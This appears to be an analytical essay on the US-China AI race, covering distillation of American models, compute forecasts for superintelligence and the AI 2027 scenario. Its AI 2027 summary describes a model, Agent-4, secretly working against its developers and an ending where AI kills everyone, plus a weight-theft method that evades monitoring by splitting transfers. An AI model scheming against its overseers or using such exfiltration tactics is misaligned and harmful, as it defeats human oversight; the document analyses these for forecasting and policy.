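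Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the claim that the practice is widespread. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found companies and universities using American models to produce training data for Qwen and other systems. Much of this work went into small, specialised models for industry, so it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models. Some Chinese models' replies also identify them as Claude or ChatGPT, but this could result from training on chatbot text from the web.

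Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions against companies that do it covertly and on an industrial scale.

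### How many months distillation is worth

The most specific estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to ChinaTalk's summary, IFP starts from a 16-fold gap in compute between the leading American and Chinese developers, counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this gap should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

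Under the lead-time formula, the 13 months imply a yearly growth rate G such that G^(13/12) = 16, so G = 16^(12/13), or about 13. China's effective compute would have to be growing 13-fold a year, through more chips and better methods together. If its chips doubled each year, methods would have to improve 6.5-fold a year, which is close to the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At the same growth rate, 6.5 months is worth a factor of four in compute, enough to reduce a 16-fold disadvantage to a fourfold one. This explains why 80,000 Hours likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

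The result depends a lot on the growth rate. The table shows how much would have to be explained by copying at other growth rates, with the 16-fold ratio and the observed lead of 6.5 months held fixed.

| Yearly growth in China's effective compute | Lead without copying | Months that copying recovers | Compute that copying is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 24 | 9-fold |
| 6-fold | 19 months | 12 | 6-fold |
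| 13-fold | 13 months | 6.5 | 4-fold |
| 30-fold | 10 months | 3 | 2.5-fold |

Across this range, copying helps the rival as much as a severalfold increase in its compute would, but less than a tenfold increase would. This fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation alone would not close a tenfold gap.

IFP's estimate of the benefit of distillation could be too low or too high. Measured rates of catch-up already include that benefit, so if IFP's 13-fold rate draws on them, the lead without distillation would be longer than 13 months and distillation would be worth more. But if ChinaTalk is right that hidden models make the real lead nine months, distillation accounts for only four months and is worth little more than a doubling of compute. IFP also relied partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, in which small models learned from a far larger one. A leading Chinese developer is training a model closer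 in size to its teacher, and may well gain less.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gave a similar estimate, telling Hindustan Times that the gap, which the newspaper puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that following close behind a leader is worth more than IFP's 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of the benefits. A company that waits a few months can also buy the same training data and practice problems for much less and learn which ideas worked.

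Several writers think Washington exaggerates how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) agrees that a strong model's outputs are an excellent starting point for teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main reason for that progress. War on the Rocks attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and cites Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as a home-grown advance. It concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

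IFP's estimate is compatible with that conclusion. It implies that China would be only about 13 months behind even without distillation. An American lead of that size would be at the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure and well short of Aschenbrenner's two years.

### Why a copier closes in without overtaking

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden the company's AI division to distill other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid trouble with the White House. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance surpass it.

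A small model shows why. Measure progress in months of American frontier progress, so that the leader advances 12 a year. Let the follower's own research advance it by h a year, and let copying close the distance D between them at a rate of c × D, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. The distance then changes at the rate

dD/dt = 12 − h − cD

The gap D stops changing when D = (12 − h)/c. If h is 6 and c is 1, the follower settles six months behind. These values are illustrative, chosen to give a gap like the real one. More copying shrinks the gap but can't close it while the follower's own research is slower than the leader's. The follower can overtake only if h is above 12, and the leader can then start copying in turn.

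But copying can raise h. Suppose that after distillation, the model that solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts solves it three times in ten. Almost every group of 16 attempts now contains both successes and failures, so the rival's own reinforcement learning starts to work and may make the model better than its teacher. Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that a distilled model gives its owner a better starting point for developing the next one, particularly as AI systems do more of the research. Epoch AI thinks that a follower can pass the frontier only through its own innovations, but that catching up first makes this easier.

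Some distilled models are already said to outperform their teachers. A White House memorandum of April 2026 maintained that models made through unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Even if GLM-5.1 is ahead in cybersecurity, it trailed GPT-5.5 overall, scoring about 150 on the ECI in April against GPT-5.5's 158.

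Copying can also lower h if it replaces original work. AI Under Heaven compares Chinese developers with Soviet engineers who had orders to copy American microchips exactly and so stayed a generation behind. The comparison is rather harsh on companies as inventive as DeepSeek, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made a similar point in 2024, when he warned that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work.

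The follower could also pass the leader if the leader slowed down, which would reduce the 12 in the equation. But a slower leader gives the follower less to copy, so the effect on the gap is smaller than it first appears.

### What cutting off access can achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting answers to train other models. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse, so that failed attempts cost money. Based on early evidence, it says the measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

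These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects distillers to adapt. Even a large cut could leave distillers with a lot of data. If a 90 percent cut applied to all of the 180 million messages, 18 million would remain, more than Anthropic disclosed in February. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.8 million, over twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's Qwen experiment. Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. For example, a customer who pays for working code has to receive the code, which is itself useful for training.

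Any effect on the lead would take time to appear. If the measures halved c from 1 to 0.5 in the model above, the gap would eventually double from 6 months to 12, but it would reach only 8.4 months after one year and 9.8 after two. If Chinese developers responded by doing more research of their own and h rose from 6 to 8, the gap would settle at 8 months instead. Hindustan Times raises this possibility, noting that Chinese researchers doubt that relying on distillation is wise and that American companies may come to regret cutting them off.

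Unlike the companies, a government project would not need to sell access to its best system. If it kept a superintelligence to itself, Chinese developers could not distill it, and the American lead might be closer to IFP's 13 months than to 6.5. They could still learn from the weaker models that American companies went on selling, and spies could steal the superintelligence.

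## Forecasts of the compute needed to train a superintelligence

Nobody knows how much compute it will take to train a superintelligence, since nobody has trained one. Most forecasts are for AI that matches humans at nearly all work, or for "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Both are a little easier to define than superintelligence, which may well take more compute. These forecasts are still the best available guide to how large the decisive training runs will be and who could afford them.

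Forecasters usually start by estimating R, the FLOP needed to train a superintelligence with the methods of some base year. They then project the effective compute of the largest affordable training run, which rises as developers spend more, chips get cheaper and methods improve. If this effective compute is E today and grows by a factor of G each year, it reaches R after ln(R/E) / ln(G) years. Past trends give at least a rough value for G, but there is no such trend for estimating R, and the values of R in one well-known forecast differ by a factor of ten trillion.

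### Cotra's biological anchors

That forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a guide to R because it is the one known example of general intelligence. "Training" a brain could mean a single childhood or hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so Cotra worked out six answers, which she called anchors.

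Three of them assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Its training compute is

F × H × D

where F is the FLOP the model uses for each second of experience, D is the number of training examples, and H is the "horizon length" in seconds. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For a customer service program, it may be a few minutes or less. If the model has to acquire something like the human ability to master new skills over months or years, it could be that long too. Cotra considered H her biggest source of uncertainty.

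She set F at about 10^16, and a reader's comment on her later post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* puts her middle value for D at 22 trillion. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is 10^16 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, which is close to her median for short horizons.

The table lists all six anchors, with the weights as Epoch AI summarises them. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

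| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Large network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% | 3 years |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Large network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years |
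| Long horizon | Large network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% | 2 years |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system that performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, like a tiny worm's. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP per second for about 10^16 seconds, or about 10^41 FLOP in total.

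The lifetime anchor is the one that should worry a government with a big lead in chips. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach full productivity:

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 took more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and it isn't transformative. Cotra never thought that 10^24 FLOP would be enough. GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge, such as what faces look like. And a brief comparison that Cotra relied on found that artificial things often cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

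She therefore raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10^27. She then gave less weight to amounts that companies could already afford, because some company would probably have built transformative AI if so little compute were enough. This moved the median to the 10^28 in the table. DeepSeek-V3 suggests that she was right to raise the figure, at least for the methods of 2024.

### How the forecast has aged

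Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which now looks too late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes this mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to rise by about 30 percent a year, but it has roughly tripled each year. With spending and hardware included, effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she expected.

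Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. She warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of her model.

This mistake affects estimates of how long a lead lasts even more than estimates of the date. If the compute needed halves every two years and the rival's chips stay constant, a tenfold compute advantage lasts 6.6 years. If it halves every three and a half years, the advantage lasts nearly 12 years. If efficiency triples every year, the advantage lasts 2.1 years. A government that trusted the forecast in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that efficiency did not threaten its lead.

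Errors in R now matter less for the date. A tenfold error in R moves the date by 1.8 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but by only about one year if it grows 10.7-fold.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra forecast transformative AI sooner than she had before, with a 35 percent chance by 2036 and a 60 percent chance by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative" and had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. AI had also improved surprisingly fast.

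AI progress has continued to surprise Cotra. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she judges that her forecasts about software engineering from that January were already "much too conservative". Her January forecasts included a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research in 2026, according to an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the post.

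### Two approaches that rely less on the brain

In 2023 Epoch AI published its Direct Approach, which estimates R from how well a model imitates human writing. The closer a model's loss is to the minimum possible, the more of its text an expert has to read to distinguish it from a human's. If an expert couldn't tell the difference even after reading a whole scientific paper, the model could presumably do the thinking that goes into papers, and cheap science would be transformative.

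Epoch AI uses a standard scaling law for the distance between a model's loss L and the floor E:

L − E = 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. On average, each token gives a perfect judge L − E units of evidence that a machine wrote the text. The judge needs ln(9), or about 2.2, units to be 90 percent sure. Epoch AI guesses that human judges need 53 times as many tokens as a perfect one.

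An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. For one to pass, L − E has to fall to 2.2 × 53 / 5,600, or about 0.021. The combination of N and D that achieves this with the least compute takes about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. For a text of 21,000 tokens, near the middle of the range that Epoch AI considers, the same arithmetic gives about 10^34 FLOP. The compute required grows with roughly the 6.5th power of the length, so a fairly arbitrary choice about what the judge reads changes the estimate several thousandfold.

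Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because automating science may take less compute than imitating scientists' prose almost perfectly. It therefore moves its estimates toward 10^25 FLOP. An estimate of 10^32 FLOP, for example, becomes 10^30. With that adjustment, the model's estimated chance that transformative AI becomes possible by 2030 is 57 percent.

The bound could also be too low. The scaling law comes from models trained on web pages, not scientific papers, and a judge who sees only the text can't tell whether the model could have run the experiments.

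Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, focused more on how quickly AI would go from doing some jobs to doing all of them. Astral Codex Ten describes his 2023 model as estimating that training an AI able to do every human job would take about 10^35 FLOP. Training one able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, would take between one and nine orders of magnitude less compute, most likely around four, which would be about 10^31 FLOP.

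The low end is based partly on human brains, which differ less than tenfold in size between more and less able people. Even the less able could probably do a fifth of all jobs. The high end is based on the gap between the training compute of AI in early 2023, which seemed far from doing 20 percent of jobs, and the 10^35 FLOP estimated for full automation. Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20 percent of jobs to all of them in about three years, because it would increasingly help with its own development, and expected superintelligence within another year.

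The leader is better off if full automation comes soon after partial automation. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, then when the leader reaches full automation, the rival has a thousand times the compute it needed for 20 percent, and its AI systems are already doing much of its research. If full automation takes only ten times as much, the rival has just reached 20 percent.

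Davidson's model originally gave a median date of 2043 for full automation. In 2025 John Crox reran it with Epoch AI's newer figures for compute and efficiency, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the result was 2030.

### How close the largest training runs are

A comparison in Berg and Ho's study of a national project suggests that the largest model of mid-2025 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is nearly three times the top of the 95 percent interval that Epoch AI gave in 2022, when it projected about 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest run of 2025.

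That run can't be compared directly with Cotra's anchors, which assume 2020 methods. If efficiency had risen threefold a year for five years, 4 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. At sixfold a year the figure would be 3 × 10^30, and at tenfold 4 × 10^31. The run exceeds the lifetime anchor at all three rates, but the short-horizon anchor only at tenfold. AI hadn't changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by then, which is some evidence against the lifetime anchor.

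Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that by 2030 a network of American data centres could support training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year for ten years, those runs would be equivalent to 10^33 to 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms. This range includes the genome and medium-horizon anchors and Davidson's requirement, so it is unsurprising that updated models often give dates around 2030.

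Newer forecasts try to infer R from what AI systems can already do. METR, a research organisation that tests these systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks the model can complete. (This is different from Cotra's horizon length, which concerns training.) In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project uses time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

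Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon has doubled with every 2.5-fold increase in effective compute, and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon ten times longer than today's best. Ten times is 3.3 doublings, so R is about 21 times today's effective compute. This method ties the forecast to evidence about real systems, but the forecaster still has to guess how long a horizon is enough. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team guessed a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months for AI that could begin to improve itself in earnest.

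In the discussion *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts his central estimate of the required compute a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He has less faith than she does in the comparison with the brain, and he thinks a lot of training on short tasks plus a little on long ones will probably be enough after a few years of tinkering.

If R is higher than these forecasters expect, training compute could take a long time to reach it. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. Repeating the growth of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years.

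### Could a far smaller run be enough?

All of these forecasts assume that developers will reach superintelligence by training ever larger versions of roughly their current systems. A minority think that someone will find a much better method that needs far less compute.

The best evidence for these forecasts is the human brain. If Cotra's estimate is right, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP as a child grows into a capable adult, so there must be some way to produce human intelligence with that little computation, even if no engineer knows it. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post thinks the true figure is closer to 10^23, less than GPT-3 used. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, 750 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six weeks. American rules let a data centre abroad rent up to about that many H100s to Chinese companies without a licence.

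Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks the right anchor for training compute lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, according to *Bio Anchors*, an account of his dispute with Cotra's forecast. Evolution found good designs by blind chance, while a child is already intelligent and learns a lot from limited experience. He expects new methods to make AI arrive sooner. MIRI's side also points to the change from apes to humans, in which a modest difference in brains seems to have produced entirely new kinds of abilities.

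Cotra replies that many companies could have afforded a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and none of them got transformative AI from it. This is good evidence that such a small run wouldn't be enough with known methods. It is little evidence about undiscovered methods, because those companies couldn't have used them.

Her objection to the genome anchor is more useful here. That anchor assumes a very compact design, with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Researchers would have to work out how genes build a brain, or find an equally good design without that knowledge. She argues that if this were easy, they would already be using such designs, because the savings would be enormous.

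Forecasts of the compute needed depend heavily on how much of a child's ability comes from evolution. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, while a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so the genome can't store a trained brain. A child must learn most of what an adult knows. But evolution may have used its vast computation to find a short set of very good learning rules. In that case, a child can learn with little computation only because the search for the rules took so much, and forecasters must estimate how much computation researchers would need to repeat that search.

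The evidence since 2020 favours the view that training a superintelligence will take large runs. Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s, but that progress has come from the existing approach and has mostly followed measurable trends. The biggest break came around 2024 with reasoning models, which are hardly a new kind of AI. Large runs therefore seem the likelier route for the next few years. A sudden, large drop in the compute needed is harder to rule out further ahead, especially if AI systems take over the search for new methods.

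### What the requirement means for a lead

If the requirement falls smoothly and starts above what anyone can afford, its level hardly affects the lead. Suppose the leader can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP and the rival one of 10^26. Each side's compute doubles every year and efficiency rises fivefold, so effective compute grows tenfold for both. If R is 10^30 with today's methods, the leader gets there in three years and the rival in four. If R is 10^33, they get there in six and seven. R cancels out when one date is subtracted from the other:

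ln(R / (E/r)) / ln(G) − ln(R/E) / ln(G) = ln(r) / ln(G)

A government can therefore estimate its lead from just the compute ratio and the growth rate, without knowing how much compute it will take to train a superintelligence.

The lead depends on the compute requirement, R, when the two sides' compute grows at different rates, because a higher requirement gives the ratio between them more time to change. If the leader's compute triples each year while the rival's doubles, the lead is about 17 months with R at 10^30 and 23 months with R at 10^33. If the rival's compute grows faster, a higher requirement shortens the lead.

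Growth rates can also change before anyone reaches R. Training compute for frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If both sides kept up that pace and efficiency rose threefold a year, a tenfold advantage would last about 10 months. If compute grew three and a half times more slowly, which is roughly the slowdown forecast in *Slowdown After 2028*, the same advantage would last 18 months. With that slowdown, a requirement high enough to delay superintelligence into the 2030s would lengthen the lead.

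A sudden discovery is much worse for the leader. Suppose superintelligence takes 10^30 FLOP until researchers in the leading country find a method that needs only 10^26. The leader has a million chips and the rival has 100,000, and each chip performs 340 trillion FLOP per second, as DeepSeek's did. The leader trains its system in a little over three days. The rival would need

10^26 / (100,000 × 3.4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.9 × 10^6 seconds

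or 34 days. If the method leaks immediately, the lead is a month. If the secret holds for six months, the lead is seven. Extra chips barely help, because even a leader that could train its system instantly would gain only three more days. Trial runs and mistakes would add some time in practice, but they would slow both sides.

The leader's chips would still be useful after the rival caught up. If each copy of the system ran on 10^16 FLOP per second, the figure Cotra used for a transformative model, the leader could run about 34,000 copies at human speed and the rival about 3,400. But if training takes little compute, many more people can look for the discovery, and the rival or a company with no government behind it might find it first.

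If the compute requirement is very high, few projects will ever be able to afford it. Epoch AI projects far fewer models at higher levels of training compute. At the prices in Berg and Ho's estimate, hardware for a run of 10^31 FLOP at the end of 2027 would cost about $65 trillion, twice the yearly output of the American economy. Only a large state or a handful of companies could come close to such a run, and they would first need years of improvements in training methods.

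A project with too few chips can't compensate by training for much longer. If training efficiency grows by a factor of G each year, any run longer than 1/ln(G) years could finish sooner by starting later and using better methods. That limit is 11 months if efficiency grows threefold a year and 5 months if it grows tenfold. Epoch AI similarly considers runs much longer than a year unlikely.

Smaller projects would normally reach superintelligence eventually as training efficiency improved, unless the improvement stopped. Cotra assumed that it would stop, after a total gain of 100-fold for the lowest anchors and 100,000-fold for the highest. Suppose R starts at 10^33 FLOP and can fall only a thousandfold, to 10^30. A leader whose largest possible run is 2 × 10^30 FLOP can then succeed. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can manage only 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so it needs five times as much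 compute as it has. Getting it would take almost five years if the rival's budget stayed constant and hardware improved 1.4-fold a year, or a little over two years if the rival doubled its compute every year.

However, Cotra's limits are probably too low. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues measured, training efficiency would have improved about 500-fold in the six years since 2020, well above the 100-fold limit she set for her two lowest anchors.

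## AI 2027: a race decided by a few months

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope for an American lead of a year or more. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive, puts America six months ahead of China in mid-2026 and only two months ahead in the summer of 2027. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people before publishing it. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. They warn that their forecast is much less reliable after 2026.

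The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. Both increasingly use AI systems to do AI research. "AI 2027" measures the effect with a "progress multiplier", which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with what human researchers would achieve alone. At a multiplier of 3, a company makes three months of ordinary algorithmic progress every month.

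### Pooled chips and a stolen model

In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, split among many companies. The Chinese leadership then begins to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share their methods, data and chips with a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and nearly all of it by August 2027.

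The extra chips don't close the gap, because OpenBrain's AI systems are speeding up its research. Chinese intelligence therefore plans to steal a model's parameters. It expects to succeed only once, since OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards. It could take Agent-1, which makes research about 50 percent faster, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it.

China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which triples the speed of research. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the model in about 25 pieces, each from a different server. They keep each transfer below a gigabyte per second to avoid an obvious spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours. One of OpenBrain's monitoring systems detects the theft too late to stop it.

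The American government responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its main site off from the internet. The president has already decided against nationalising OpenBrain, on the advice of technology executives who say it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". Officials later draw up a plan to seize other American companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, but keep it in reserve.

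A stolen AI that can do AI research helps a thief more than a stolen product would, because it speeds up the thief's own research. The benefit fades, though. By August, DeepCent is working at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and has fallen two months behind. That gap is roughly what you would expect from their speeds. If OpenBrain had worked at a constant speed since the theft, a rival at half that speed would be three months behind after six months. The actual gap is shorter because OpenBrain has been accelerating and so made most of its progress recently.

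The two-month gap shapes the story's most important decision, which is whether OpenBrain should carry on after its researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. Stopping to investigate could give China the lead. AI 2027 follows both choices and recommends neither. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it returns to a safer model, the government merges the leading American projects, and the United States uses its larger stock of compute to get a favourable deal with China's weaker superintelligence.

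### Why one project's share of the chips matters most

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. Individual companies had much smaller shares than their countries. Google had about 15 percent of the world's chips, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent.

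The scenario assumes that China puts 10 of its 15 percent into one project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The compute ratio between the two projects is then only 1.5 to 2, although the ratio between the countries is still 5. The table shows how much this matters under the lead-time formula, for different growth rates of the rival's effective compute.

| Who has the chips | Compute ratio | Lead time at 5-fold growth a year | Lead time at 10-fold |
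|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI against DeepSeek, nobody pools | 5 to 10 | 12 to 17 months | 8 to 12 months |
| Leading American company against a Chinese national project | 1.5 to 2 | 3 to 5 months | 2 to 4 months |
| Both countries pool everything | 5 | 12 months | 8 months |

If we use the ratio between projects, fivefold growth is enough for a gap close to the three to six months that AI 2027 predicts. The first row exaggerates what China would gain by pooling, because other Chinese companies have more chips than DeepSeek and because methods leak between companies. Even so, pooling could plausibly shorten China's lag by several months.

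Each country can pool its compute only once. In August 2027 of the scenario, DeepCent already has nearly all of China's compute, which is 10 percent of the world's. OpenBrain has 20 percent, and other American companies have another 50. If the US government used its plan to seize data centres, OpenBrain's share would rise to 50 percent, and China would have no similar reserve. A leading country that hasn't pooled its chips is therefore in a stronger position than you would think from the gap between the top projects, provided it can merge them quickly.

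AI 2027 considers its assumptions generous to China, because it expects the United States to enforce its chip controls badly and hardly pool its chips at all. Its confidence depends on when AI systems take over AI research. In its view, China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement remains mediocre, and it agrees that China will be in a strong position if AI systems take over the research only then.

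AI 2027 is less convincing about talent. In its model, AI systems multiply the research workforce a thousandfold, with each worker as good as the best human, yet progress becomes only 25 times faster because there isn't enough compute for experiments. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would barely matter. But if progress rises with a fixed power of the workforce, these figures imply an exponent of ln(25)/ln(1000), or about 0.47. Four times the talent would then make research about 1.9 times faster, which is not negligible in such a close race. China would still need enough chips to test the extra researchers' ideas.

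### How reality compares

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions from early 2026, reports that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario takes 32 months to go from April 2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take 49 months and end in May 2029. This is only a rough guide, because the scenario depends on acceleration, and an early delay could have a larger or smaller effect later.

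Part of the shortfall comes from a bad starting estimate. In a comment published by AI Futures Project (2026), one author says they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. They now think the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025, and suggest that the 65 percent grade is therefore arguably too harsh. But everything in the second half of the story depends on the speed-up, so a delay of most of a year matters.

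The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* shortened the forecasts slightly again and reported somewhat more confidence in them. The scenario's six-month gap for mid-2026 is also close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has measured. Its political predictions have fared worse, because there is little evidence so far that Beijing has decided to merge its companies' efforts.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, also includes the theft. In it, American companies are about a month apart, and DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2.

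### What a month is worth

A lead of a few months matters little at the ordinary speed of research, but it becomes much larger once AI systems do the research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and training efficiency normally triples every year. The table shows what happens if research runs at 5 or 20 times its former pace.

| Pace of research | Ordinary progress made in six months | Efficiency gained in six months | How long a tenfold compute advantage lasts if the rival has the same pace |
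|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 6 months | 1.7-fold | 25 months |
| 5x | 2.5 years | 16-fold | 5 months |
| 20x | 10 years | 59,000-fold | 1.3 months |

At the old pace, a six-month lead means the leader gets 1.7 times as much out of each chip as its rival does. At 20 times that pace, a six-month lead would mean a 59,000-fold advantage, which is more than all the progress Ho and his colleagues measured for 2012 to 2023. Methods would probably reach some limit before improving that much, but even a small fraction of that gain would outweigh any plausible difference in chips.

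But as the last column shows, a compute advantage gives a shorter lead if the rival's research speeds up just as much. Faster research therefore makes each month of lead more valuable but a long lead harder to achieve.

Which effect is larger depends on when the rival automates its own research. Suppose the leader automates its research in January and then progresses at 20 times the old pace, while its rival, six months behind, continues at the old pace. By the time the rival reaches the same threshold in July, the leader has made ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. Measured at that pace, the rival's lag has grown from six months to ten years.

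If the rival then also works at 20 times the old pace, it covers those ten years in six months. It is still six months behind, but the gap in capability is 20 times larger than at the start and stays that size. If its smaller stock of chips lets it reach only 10 times the old pace, it needs a year to reach the leader's July level, so it also falls further behind in time. But if the leader hits a limit in July, a rival working at 20 times the old pace catches up the following January.

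*AI 2027* shows the same effect with two companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In 2026 DeepCent is six months behind, which amounts to about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress because OpenBrain is making that progress around 1.5 times as fast as usual. In the summer of 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's algorithmic progress accelerates from 10 to 25 times the usual speed during that time, so the gap amounts to about three years of ordinary progress. The American lead is therefore a third as long but represents roughly four times as much algorithmic progress. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because the supply of chips grows at its usual speed. The lead also leaves only two months for anyone who has to inspect the system or negotiate with Beijing.

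### Can software progress feed on itself?

All of this assumes that AI systems can make research many times faster. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that they plausibly could, even without more chips. Their "software intelligence explosion" begins when AI can do every part of AI research. The AI systems then improve their own software, which makes them better at research and lets them improve the software further.

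Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The outcome depends on how the two forces compare. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Once AI systems do the research, twice the efficiency means roughly twice the effort per day. In a simple model, each doubling of efficiency then takes

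2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, so when the first takes a month, the whole endless series would fit into about three and a half months. If r is 1, doublings arrive at a steady rate. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and the explosion fizzles out.

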